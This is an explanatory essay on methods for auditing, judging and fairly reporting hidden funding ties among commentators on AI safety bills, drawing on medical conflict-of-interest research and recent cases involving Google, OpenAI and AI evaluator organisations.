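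The same audit offers a rough test of the register, Open Payments. Of the 33 authors who declared a conflict, 28 had payments listed there. The other five may have had ties that the register doesn't cover. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* also warns that a company may report to the register a fee that the doctor turned down or that went to the doctor's employer.

For AI, audits that did not use a payments register are the more useful precedents. *Consistency of Financial Interest Disclosures in the Biomedical Literature* (Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues, 2008) examined 746 articles on coronary stents from a single year, by 2,985 authors, and checked whether each author declared the same interests every time. Someone who names a company in March and none in June has probably left something out. This method takes few resources, but it misses anyone who never declares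 anything.

Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, compared the company's lists of researchers it had supported with the papers that thanked it. Coca-Cola and several subsidiaries had published the names of 218 researchers and experts after the scandal over the Global Energy Balance Network. Serôdio and colleagues found 331 papers that thanked the company and met the lists' criteria. These papers had 907 authors, only 42 of whom were on the lists.

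That is under 5 per cent, but the figure makes the lists look worse than they were. A grant usually goes to one or two people, and a paper may have ten authors. Serôdio and colleagues therefore e-mailed 131 corresponding authors whose names were missing. Fourteen confirmed that Coca-Cola had funded them, and 29 said it had not. Most of the rest didn't reply. The 14 confirmations are the best evidence that the lists were incomplete. (Coca-Cola said that several people had declined to be named and that they had received about $38,000 between them.)

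Thirty-eight academics were on Coca-Cola's lists, but none of their indexed papers declared the company's support. Some of these academics may have received money for something other than research. Coca-Cola changed its American list at least four times in six months, so an auditor who uses a company's list should save a dated copy.

### Whether a co-author is a tie

Many people would object to the 2026 audit's third kind of tie, because someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher may have received nothing from Microsoft. The two may have been students together, or the paper may have had thirty authors who never met. The Coca-Cola survey partly supports this objection, because two-thirds of respondents were named as authors on a funded paper but said they had not been funded themselves.

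In AI research the definition would also cover nearly everyone, so it wouldn't help readers tell researchers apart. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) sorted the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Nearly 28 per cent of the papers had an author from a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. An academic who publishes a few papers a year in this field will soon have a company co-author.

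Bosten and Kleinberg used a much narrower definition, counting only company affiliations printed on the paper. By that measure, the audit of social media research would have reported 8 per cent instead of 49.

There is a good argument for counting some collaborations, though. In a 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues pointed out that technology companies decide who gets the data that researchers need. A professor whose next three papers depend on Meta's data has a reason to stay on good terms with Meta, even if Meta pays them nothing. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* adds that academics who work with a platform often rely on its categories and software for sorting posts, which outsiders can't check.

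These arguments apply to collaborations in which the company provided something the academic couldn't get elsewhere, but hardly to a paper with an old friend who now works at Google. An audit can report each kind of tie separately and leave co-authorship out of the headline figure, so that readers who find co-authorship too broad a measure can ignore it. O'Connor writes that academics with company ties called the team's work polemical and unfair to technology companies. Separate figures wouldn't have satisfied all of them, but would have removed the most reasonable complaint.

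### A design for op-eds and testimony on AI bills

Most of the public argument over AI laws takes place in newspapers and legislative committees, which none of these audits covered. Anyone planning to audit either should first check whether someone already has, by searching for the names of the bills as well as "conflict of interest" and by asking the watchdog groups that follow the subject.

Two studies in medicine can serve as models. *Financial conflicts of interest among editorialists in high-impact journals* (Kaestner and Prasad, 2017) examined people who write opinion pieces for medical journals. Another team searched X for posts from 2022 in which doctors seemed to endorse a drug or device, then looked the doctors up in Open Payments. MDedge (2024) reported that nearly one in three had not disclosed payments from the manufacturer.

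For AI, the set could be every signed opinion piece that names SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act in a fixed list of newspapers and magazines, plus every witness at the committee hearings on those bills. For each bill, it should run from introduction to the governor's signature or veto. It has to include supporters of the bills as well as critics. Company employees who write under their job titles belong in a separate group, because readers already know whom they work for.

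One pair of researchers should sort the texts into support, opposition and neither, without knowing anything about the authors' funding. A different pair should search for ties without seeing the texts. Otherwise someone who dislikes an argument may search its author's records for longer. A time limit, such as three hours per person, and a fixed list of records would also help prevent this.

The main count could include payments, jobs, shares and grants from AI developers or their investors over the previous three years. Using the same period for every author makes them comparable. Another column can show whether an omission broke a rule, though the entry will often be "unknown" because the newspaper won't say what it asked authors to disclose. Grants from charities that campaign on AI risk should have their own column. So should links to institutes that don't name their donors, such as Margaret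 Tindall's $30,000 from the Wexcombe Institute. The auditor should save the page as it first appeared, including the note about the author, and check the print edition if there is one.

To measure sensitivity, the auditor could request outside-income forms for all the authors at public universities and check what share of the ties on those forms the ordinary search had found. The auditor has to do this separately for critics and supporters, because one side's funding may be easier to find. Suppose that 30 per cent of each group have a tie, but the critics hold shares in private companies and the supporters have grants that a foundation lists on its website. If the search finds half of the critics' ties and nine-tenths of the supporters', the audit will report ties for 15 per cent of critics and 27 per cent of supporters. Someone would then cite the difference as proof that supporters have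 more to hide, although the true rates are the same.

Small samples are another problem. If an audit of 120 critics and 80 supporters found undisclosed ties among 30 per cent of the critics and 20 per cent of the supporters, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 12 points. An audit of that size could show that undisclosed ties exist on both sides and roughly how common they are, but not which side has more.

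Before publishing, the auditor should send each person their entry and ask for corrections. This takes weeks, but it catches wrong dates and ties that belong to someone else with the same name, and some people will volunteer ties that the search missed. The auditor can then release the anonymous totals with the full method, and keep each person's file in case they ask to see it.

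## Judging what a tie shows about an argument

A funding tie shows who paid a critic, but not whether the money made the critic's argument worse. Researchers in medicine have compared sponsored with unsponsored work for decades, and have usually found that sponsored work favours the sponsor more often. They know much less about why, and the reason affects how far a reader should discount a particular critic.

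### The size of the funding effect

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of the research on second-hand smoke. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that the smoke was not harmful, against 10 of the 75 by other authors (13 per cent). Differences in the reviews' quality, topic, year and peer review did not explain the gap. The reviewers had much the same studies available, so they must have disagreed largely about which ones to trust and how to read them. Op-ed writers make the same kind of choice about the evidence they use.

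In medicine as a whole the effect is much smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug, so readers can't rely on those checks to catch whatever causes the difference.

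*Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (2020) provides the closest evidence on opinion. In it, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues examined whether authors with financial conflicts recommended drugs and devices more often than authors without them. The table shows their results and those of Lundh and colleagues. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Work compared | How many times as likely to favour the product | Plausible range |
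|---|---|---|
| Drug and device studies: results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Drug and device studies: conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews together | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |
| Guidelines alone | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Opinion pieces alone | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |

The figure for opinion pieces is the highest and the least certain. It fits a very large effect, and it also fits none. Nejstgaard and colleagues warn that the authors with conflicts may have differed from the others in more than money. (Bero co-wrote both reviews as well as the tobacco study, so the three don't come from entirely separate teams.)

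Studies of value for money are also fairly close to policy, because they depend on assumptions about costs. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reported that every company-sponsored study found its statin, a cholesterol drug, to be good value. But sponsored work doesn't always favor the sponsor's product. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal experiments, found larger benefits in the studies without company money. A company about to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate results from animals.

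None of these studies covers writing about AI laws, and it isn't obvious how their numbers would apply to it. A drug company wants its drug to look good, whereas AI companies disagree with each other about the same bill. An op-ed also has no registered question or measured outcome to compare with its conclusion. The medical evidence justifies asking who funds a critic, but using 1.27 or any of the other ratios to calculate how much less to believe that critic would be a mistake.

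### Three explanations for one pattern

The money may have changed the critic's mind, the sponsor may have picked someone who already agreed with it (the selection effect), or the same expertise may have led to both the job and the opinion. An engineer who has trained large models may get consulting work because of that experience, and may also have learned from it that a bill's shutdown requirement can't work.

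All three would produce the same figures. Suppose 100 law professors write about an AI bill, and 20 of them oppose it. A company then starts funding ten of the opponents. All ten funded professors oppose the bill, compared with 11 per cent of the others (10 of 90). That gap is about as wide as the one in the tobacco reviews, though nobody has changed their mind. If the money lets each of the ten write five op-eds a year while everyone else writes one, the opponents' share of the op-eds rises from 20 to 43 per cent.

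Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that something like this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Some wanted to count deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drug made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks. Companies funded the second group, whose members published prolifically and later wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps more. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry.

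To check that selection alone could do this, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists choosing between a drug that worked 45 per cent of the time and no treatment, which worked 50 per cent of the time. Each scientist's method had its own bias, and a company funded those whose methods made the drug look good. The funded scientists could run more experiments, and newcomers tended to copy the methods of the most productive scientists. The money did not directly change any scientist's beliefs, but the community still settled on the right answer less often than it did without the company, and more funding made this worse. A public funder that rewarded productive scientists made it worse still, because the company's money had already made the scientists it chose more productive.

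The simulation assumes that the company knows each scientist's slant in advance, which no real company could. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) drops this assumption and has the company learn from the scientists' results instead. The company could still shift the consensus. Adding a funder that awarded grants at random seemed to counteract the bias.

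If funders only selected critics who already agreed with them, each critic's opinion is as credible as it was before the funding, but the number of critics becomes misleading. A legislator who hears from ten such opponents of a bill shouldn't treat them as a random sample of professors, even if all ten are sincere.

### Misleading people with sound studies

A sponsor may not need to fund anyone to mislead policymakers. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated policymakers who learned from a few scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist passed on only the genuine findings that happened to point the wrong way. In many runs, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

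In an invented example, twenty teams study whether safety audits reduce accidents at AI companies. Each team looks at ten pairs of similar companies, one audited and one not, and counts the pairs in which the audited company did better. Suppose that audits do help, and the audited company does better 55 per cent of the time. About a quarter of these studies will still suggest, purely by chance, that audits do harm. An opponent of audits finds five such studies and sends them to a legislator. The audited company did better in four of the ten pairs in three of the studies, and in three of the ten pairs in the other two.

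The legislator starts out thinking the true figure is equally likely to be 55 per cent or 45 per cent. After reading the five studies, she should put the chance that audits help at about 6 per cent. If she had read all twenty, and they had found the audited company ahead in 110 of the 200 pairs, she should have put it at 98 per cent. Every study she read was honest, and her arithmetic was right. She went wrong because she didn't know that someone with an interest in the outcome had chosen the studies.

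Larger studies give a propagandist fewer misleading results to share. With 100 pairs per study, only about 13 per cent of studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 pairs almost none would. Policymakers are also harder to mislead when they listen to more scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a journalist who, for balance, always reported one result from each side. Policymakers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than those who saw all the results.

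The simulation can't show how often this happens in real politics. The propagandist in it could be on either side, and a campaign for AI safety laws that circulated only the most alarming test results would mislead a legislator in the same way.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Dates are usually the easiest evidence to get. If a critic published the same view years before the first payment, the money can't have created it, though it may have sustained or amplified it. The comparison requires texts from both periods, such as Morganroth's papers of 1978 and 1986. A change of mind soon after the first payment is more suspicious, but the critic may have learned something on the job. It helps to check whether people with similar knowledge and no tie changed their minds at about the same time.

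How a sponsor treats a funded person who disagrees with it is even more revealing. Robert Winkle, another of the heart researchers, had company funding until he identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies then cancelled his contracts. The money evidently hadn't bought Winkle's conclusions, but his colleagues could see that an unwelcome finding might end their own funding. A sponsor's choice of whom to fund can therefore put pressure on researchers even if nobody threatens them.

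Drafts and contracts can show who controlled the text. If the sponsor added the central claim, or removed a sentence admitting that the bill would do some good, the published article is partly the sponsor's, whatever its author believes. Correcting a spelling mistake means little. The contract terms to look for are payment for each article, sponsor approval before publication and the sponsor's right to cancel at short notice. A contract that guarantees the researcher's freedom to publish rules out a veto, but the sponsor may still have chosen the researcher because it knew what they would say.

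An investigator can also look for issues on which the critic's stated principles and the sponsor's interests conflict. A critic who opposes all AI regulation on free-market grounds should also oppose a rule that would mainly burden the sponsor's rivals. If the critic makes an exception for that rule, expertise and principle become less convincing explanations for the critic's views. One exception proves little, since people can be inconsistent for reasons other than money.

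Several explanations are often partly true. A company may pick an expert who agrees with it, and the expert may then become reluctant to reconsider. When the documents don't show which explanations apply, the investigator should say so and leave the critic's motives out of the report.

### Whether an argument stands on its merits

An argument's soundness doesn't depend on who pays for it, which is why many people object that funding ties don't matter. This objection works for claims like those about SB 1047 that anyone could settle by reading the bill.

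Kumar takes up this objection in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, imagining a reader who finds an argument sound but rejects it because its author has a grant from Anthropic. He agrees that this would be silly, but replies that a funded philosopher may choose convenient questions, answer weak objections at length and hurry past strong ones, and that readers can't see those choices on the page.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study by academics and Meta in which leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The initial test gave a p-value of 0.015, well below the usual limit of 0.05. After correcting for the number of things it had tested, the team got 0.076 and treated the result as not significant. In an earlier study of how its platform benefits well-being, Meta had used a limit of 0.1, under which the same result would have counted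 as significant. Either limit is defensible, but a reader would have to compare the two papers to notice that the limit was stricter for the harm than for the benefit.

A practical approach is to list the claims an argument depends on and mark those a reader can check. If Margaret Tindall, the invented law professor, says that an audit costs $2 million and cites invoices, a reader can check the figure. If she offers it as her professional judgement, readers have to rely on her, so the tie should lower their trust in that claim but not in the rest of the argument.

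### Whether the profession is biased the other way

Kumar's larger complaint is that careers and grants reward philosophers for hostility to AI. He draws on *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* (Königs 2025) and adds that academics have their own grievances, since chatbots have made it harder to set essays and threaten the status of people who earn their living from their knowledge. On this view, a few company-funded enthusiasts make the literature slightly less lopsided.

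In the comments under O'Connor and Callender's post, Callender answered that a few industry-funded authors had been enough in the debates over tobacco and climate change, because their work reached Congress, local commissions and the media. Kumar replied that he had been responding only to the charge that industry was flooding the field. He maintained that professional incentives distort philosophy more than company money does, and called the demand for disclosure "correct but misleading".

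Callender is right that a minority can be enough. The legislator in the example above changed her mind after five studies out of twenty. But this doesn't show that Kumar is wrong about the profession. Professional interests may well affect advice. Nejstgaard and colleagues found that medical guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening as those without. Their study covered only 12 guidelines, and the plausible range for that ratio, 0.92 to 4.77, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

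Even if Kumar is right about the size of the bias, company money wouldn't correct it. Someone who wants to know whether an audit bill would work isn't helped by hearing from one group that exaggerates AI's harms and another that is paid to play them down. The bias Kumar describes also needn't lead to support for safety laws in particular, because a philosopher who writes about surveillance or lost jobs may think that bills about catastrophic risk address the wrong problem. And readers can allow for the habits of an author's profession once they know what it is, but not for a consultancy that nobody has mentioned.

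### Whether disclosure makes matters worse

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. The experimenters paid some advisers when the volunteers guessed accurately and others when the volunteers guessed high.

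| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's average suggestion | Volunteer's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. They may have felt that misleading a volunteer was acceptable once the volunteer had been warned, or they may have been trying to offset the discount they expected. The volunteers did discount the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were higher than if they had not been warned.

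In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as an Expertise Cue* (2018), Sunita Sah, Prashant Malaviya and Debora Thompson found that people who read a blog post without much thought could trust its author more when the post disclosed a conflict of interest, apparently because a link to a company suggested expertise. People who thought carefully trusted the author less.

These experiments are a good reason not to treat disclosure as a cure, but a weaker reason to abandon it. The volunteers with the jar had one adviser and no way to check the advice, whereas a reader of an op-ed can look for a second opinion. Disclosures also help people other than the immediate reader. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that researchers could compare sponsored and unsponsored trials because most trial reports declare their funding. The volunteers did best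 when their adviser had no reason to mislead them (the first row of the table), so on a contested bill an editor may do better to commission an author without a stake than to print a careful disclosure from an author with one.

### Ranking ties by strength

Some ties give far more reason for doubt than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, based on how much the person stands to gain or lose, whether the company can still take the benefit away, and how closely the benefit is connected to the text.

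| Tie | Why it ranks here | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Attending the same conference as company staff | Nobody has gained anything | The company paid for a luxurious trip and chose the guests |
| One paper with a company employee, or a company job that ended years ago | The person has little left to gain | Unsold shares, or a promise not to criticise the company |
| Company money given to the person's university, or a grant from a donor who owns AI shares | The person may not know about it | The donor chooses the project or supplies most of the budget |
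| The person's own research grant, now finished | The company can't take it back | The person is applying for another |
| A current grant, or data and computing unavailable elsewhere | The company can withdraw it | The company must approve the research |
| Current consulting, employment or shares | Income or wealth depends on the company | The bill would directly affect the company |
| Payment for a particular text | The sponsor is buying the argument | The sponsor chose the subject or edited the draft |

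The order is mostly a matter of judgement, but some evidence links heavier involvement with more favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Selection could also explain the difference, since a company may prefer to pay alone for a trial it expects to succeed.

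The amount matters as well as the type of tie. A $200 fee for an article ranks high by type but is unlikely to sway a well-paid professor, while a research grant that pays for a whole laboratory might.

Each link in a chain of payments needs its own rank. Tindall received $30,000 from the Wexcombe Institute, the fictional think tank whose director suggested her op-ed. Her tie to Wexcombe is therefore strong, but any tie to an AI company has no rank because nobody has shown that a company's money reached Wexcombe.

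### Are the AI evaluators independent?

Readers can apply the same ranking to people who test AI models. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wants AI companies to let "embedded" outside evaluators work inside them if the evaluators are "meaningfully independent". In a blog post of 28 November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's own members would struggle to meet that condition. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

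Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on the board of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another member of the forum. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity. Both histories come from the organisations' public web pages, so neither is concealed. The post includes no reply from either man or the organisations.

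On the ranking above, most of these ties are weak or moderate. Dattani's two roles link one evaluator to another and are not in themselves a tie to an AI company. Hedley's past job at OpenAI would matter more if he still held shares, but it's unclear from the post whether he does. The donors' money is an indirect tie, and its strength depends on how much of an evaluator's budget it provides, whether the donor still owns the shares, and who decides which projects to fund.

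It is also unclear which way the money would bias an evaluator. An investor in an AI company might prefer lenient evaluations, while a charity that worries about catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Kumar suggests that even research on AI's dangers could suit the companies, by making the technology look enormously powerful. A tie that could bias an evaluator in either direction is still a conflict of interest, but readers can't tell from the tie alone how to correct for the bias.

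Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that the donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and the former employees have sold their shares. He answers that his concern is the structure and how it looks to the public, not anyone's intentions. He borrows a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust an assessment materially less. METR wrote the test for conflicts among the staff working on a particular assessment, and Bak-Coleman extends it to the funding of whole organisations. This is reasonable to ask, but it is a stricter standard than the one METR set itself.

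His argument is stronger as a claim about selection. If a small group of like-minded donors decides which evaluators exist, twelve organisations that agree do not provide twelve independent opinions, even if every evaluator is honest. The post's evidence supports that claim better than it supports the word "manufacturing" in the title, which implies that someone set out to create a false appearance.

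The companies' control over access may be a bigger threat to independence than the donors. An evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, which puts access in the fifth row of the table. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that in an earlier collaboration between academics and Meta, the company had to approve every experiment, and the outside observer called this "independence by permission". A reader judging an evaluator would want to see its budget broken down by donor and its access agreement, especially who can delay or cut a report. It would also help to know what happened to the last evaluator who published something a company or donor disliked.

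## Reporting a hidden tie accurately and fairly

An investigator can find a real payment and still misreport it. The claim "a think tank paid her to oppose the bill" needs more evidence than "a think tank paid her", and a writer can easily substitute the first for the second without noticing.

It helps to keep a file that matches every factual sentence in the draft to a supporting document. The file should include the critic's text as it first appeared, the record of the tie with its dates and amount, the venue's disclosure rule at the time, and a list of the searches that found nothing. If a sentence has no supporting document, the reporter has to cut it or put it to the person concerned as a question.

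### Choosing the words

| Wording | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Her op-ed did not state the fee" | The fee existed and the text left it out | Proof of the fee, and the first published version with the note about the author |
| "She was paid by the company" | The company's money went to her | A contract, payment record or disclosure form, or her own confirmation |
| "She was paid by a group that the company funds" | Two separate payments | A dated record of each |
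| "She broke the journal's rule" | She had a duty to disclose | The rule in force at the time, and what she told the editor |
| "She was paid to write it" | The fee was for this text | A contract, invoice or letter that connects the two |
| "She concealed the fee" | She meant to hide it | A letter that shows the aim, or an answer she knew was false |

"Failed to disclose" suggests that the critic had a duty to disclose, even though it sounds neutral. "Linked to" is true of almost anyone, and many readers will take it to mean a payment, so it is better to say what the link is. Adding "appears to" doesn't make up for a lack of evidence.

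Take this headline about Margaret Tindall, the invented law professor: "Big Tech secretly paid professor to attack AI safety bill". The investigator's documents support something narrower:

"Margaret Tindall's op-ed against the audit bill did not mention the $30,000 she earned in 2025 from the Wexcombe Institute, which received $1.2 million from a group that opposed the bill."

The new version omits "Big Tech" because nobody knows who funds the group, "secretly" because Tindall reported the income to her university, and "paid to attack" because no document connects the money to the op-ed. It is duller, but Tindall would struggle to dispute any of it. The next sentence should include the e-mail in which Wexcombe's director suggested the op-ed, along with Tindall's reply that she never asked who funds the institute.

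### "Google Academics Inc."

The Google Transparency Project's 2017 list of 329 papers that Google had "in some way funded" shows the trouble a loose phrase can cause. In *Academics on Google's payroll?*, Bridy and Perzanowski (2017), two law professors whose work was on the list, objected that the phrase covered people who had never received anything from Google. Some scholars were listed because they had received small stipends for summer work as graduate students. Others had worked at law clinics that received money from settlements of lawsuits against Google. Perzanowski was listed only because he had written papers with someone who had worked at such a clinic.

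The publisher, now called the Tech Transparency Project, replied that its database named Perzanowski's co-author as the funded person, not Perzanowski. That was correct, but anyone who saw the paper on a list of Google-funded research could easily have missed the distinction. The project defended including the stipends by saying that Google gives them to promising students to influence their later work. Google said its grants were for particular pieces of research and were not meant to shape what academics wrote afterwards. Even if the project was right about the motive, a summer stipend did not pay for a paper written years later.

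The project also got its most important percentage wrong. The Google Transparency Project wrote that authors had failed to disclose Google's money in 26 per cent of cases "even when they were directly funded". There were 85 such papers, which is 26 per cent of all 329 but 47 per cent of the 179 with direct funding. The project had therefore understated its best finding, while its headline figure of two-thirds undisclosed depended heavily on indirect ties. (The 47 per cent is itself slightly too high, since at least one of the 85 papers did disclose the funding.)

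Other parts of the report were more careful. For one think-tank director, it listed ten papers by title and date and marked the four that had disclosed Google's support, so readers could check each one. Bridy and Perzanowski agreed that the project had found some troubling examples.

The publisher's own funding made the report easier to dismiss. Almost a year earlier, Roberts (2016) had reported in *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* that Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, contributed to the project. An Oracle executive confirmed this and described the company as "one of many" contributors. The deputy director of the Campaign for Accountability, the non-profit that ran the project, would not name the others or say why not. The project had argued that academics should disclose corporate funding of any size, but did not apply that standard to itself. This does not make any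 entry in its database false.

### How a coalition became "research groups"

On 1 April 2026 the San Francisco Standard published "Kids groups say they didn't know OpenAI was behind their child safety coalition", a story about a campaign that OpenAI funded and the organisations it had asked for support. Other outlets retold the story, and some changed it.

Wilkins's version had a headline about "Nonprofit Research Groups" and OpenAI "Funding Their Work". Anyone who read only the headline could have thought that OpenAI had secretly paid for academic papers. The article itself correctly described child-safety groups that the coalition had asked to endorse its proposals. Writers often don't choose their own headlines, so it is worth asking to see them before publication.

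A Times of India headline also changed a quotation. An unnamed non-profit leader had told the Standard, "I don't want to say they're outright lying", and then called the coalition's e-mails "pretty misleading". The headline turned this into "They are outright lying" and attributed it to upset parents.

Some of the retellings also left out facts that helped OpenAI. The coalition and an OpenAI executive had told the Standard that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on children's safety with AI, according to a French article, *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*. Wilkins included no reply. Gizmodo reported only that OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's questions, so its readers would not have known that the company had answered the Standard's.

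The most detailed retelling, *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), came from a company that sells privacy software. It reports that a flyer attached to the February e-mails mentioned OpenAI in small print, and that the mention was gone by March. "Secretly" therefore fits the March e-mails better than the February ones. One of the 14 organisations listed as members first learned of OpenAI's role when the Standard called. Zukas is openly hostile to OpenAI, so anyone reusing these details should check them against the Standard's article.

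### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has also made accusations about hidden funding. In 2025 it was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a rival company, and it suspected that competitors were funding the non-profits that criticised its restructuring. It served subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on at least seven of these non-profits, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

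One was Encode, the group with three full-time staff that helped promote SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and had not "fully disclosed" its funding (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). The question was fair, because the public should be able to learn this about any group that campaigns for or against safety laws.

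Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that Musk did not fund the group. The subpoena asked for documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and for communications with him and Mark Zuckerberg. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said no such documents existed. But he also said OpenAI had demanded his private communications about SB 53, which would reveal much more about Encode's campaign than about its donors. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics.

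Kwon denied this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said serving a subpoena through a sheriff was standard procedure and OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only sent comments on making it consistent with other standards. Calvin argued those comments could have exempted OpenAI from important parts of the law. Joshua Achiam, a manager at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

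Some of the evidence for hidden backers was poor. The chair of another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, but the owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street.

Kwon also found it suspicious that the Midas Project, the watchdog group, had formed around the time Musk sued. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, answered that the group was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money. By his account, the group formed in about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. But new groups often form when a subject is in the news, and the date doesn't show who funded this one.

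Johnston said OpenAI could have had this answer by asking once, while O'Leary said the groups kept dodging the question. An investigator can avoid this kind of dispute by asking in writing and keeping a dated copy. Johnston also reported that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project after news coverage of the subpoena, so an accusation can do damage before anyone has proved it.

Encode told OpenAI it wouldn't hand over anything. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The verdict didn't settle who funded the non-profits.

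### Checks before publication

These cases suggest several checks:

- Read the original document or article, and compare every quotation and the headline with it.
- Write out both numbers behind each percentage. This would have caught the Google project's 26 per cent.
- Look for an innocent explanation of each clue, such as an old street name.
- List people who received money separately from people whose employer or co-author did.
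- Ask only for information that bears on the tie. A demand for someone's contacts with journalists looks like an attack on their work.
- Give someone who disagrees with the draft the file and ask them to find a sentence it doesn't support.
- Name the investigation's own funders in the report itself, along with any personal stake in the dispute.

The last check is awkward for groups that promise their donors anonymity. They can at least state how much of their budget comes from unnamed donors and whether those donors include any AI company, investor in AI or campaign for AI safety. Someone who has a grant from a safety charity and investigates critics of safety laws should mention the grant near the top of the report.

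### Asking for comment and naming people

A fair request for comment includes the claims the investigator plans to publish and the documents behind them. The investigator could ask Tindall: "Did Wexcombe pay you $30,000 in 2025? Did its director suggest your op-ed, and did anyone there see a draft? What did the newspaper ask about your outside income?" The newspaper, Wexcombe and any company in the story should get their own questions.

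A week is a reasonable time to allow for a reply when nothing urgent depends on the story. The reply should appear next to the claim it answers, not in the last paragraph. "Declined to comment" means that the person answered but chose to say nothing. If they never answered, the investigator should check that the address was right before reporting that they did not respond.

The case for naming someone is strongest when they argued publicly about a bill while taking money from a company with a stake in it. The case is weak for a doctoral student on a company fellowship, or for a professor whose university joined an industry alliance. An investigator can usually describe such ties without naming anyone. People who turned money down also deserve care. A Michigan law professor who had apparently turned down Google's request complained that the 2017 report still included e-mails about his discussions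 with the company. The project said it had not meant to question his objectivity.

### Defamation law

Someone whose reputation suffers from a false statement may be able to sue for defamation, though the law varies widely between countries. In the United States, public officials and public figures must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. The Supreme Court set this standard for officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures. A professor who campaigns on a bill may count as a public figure in that debate, but a little-known academic may not, and in most states would need to prove only that the publisher was careless.

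English law is harder on publishers. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, but the publisher must then prove that the statement was substantially true or rely on another defence. One of these protects statements on matters of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing them served that interest. A record of asking the person for their side helps show that the belief was reasonable.

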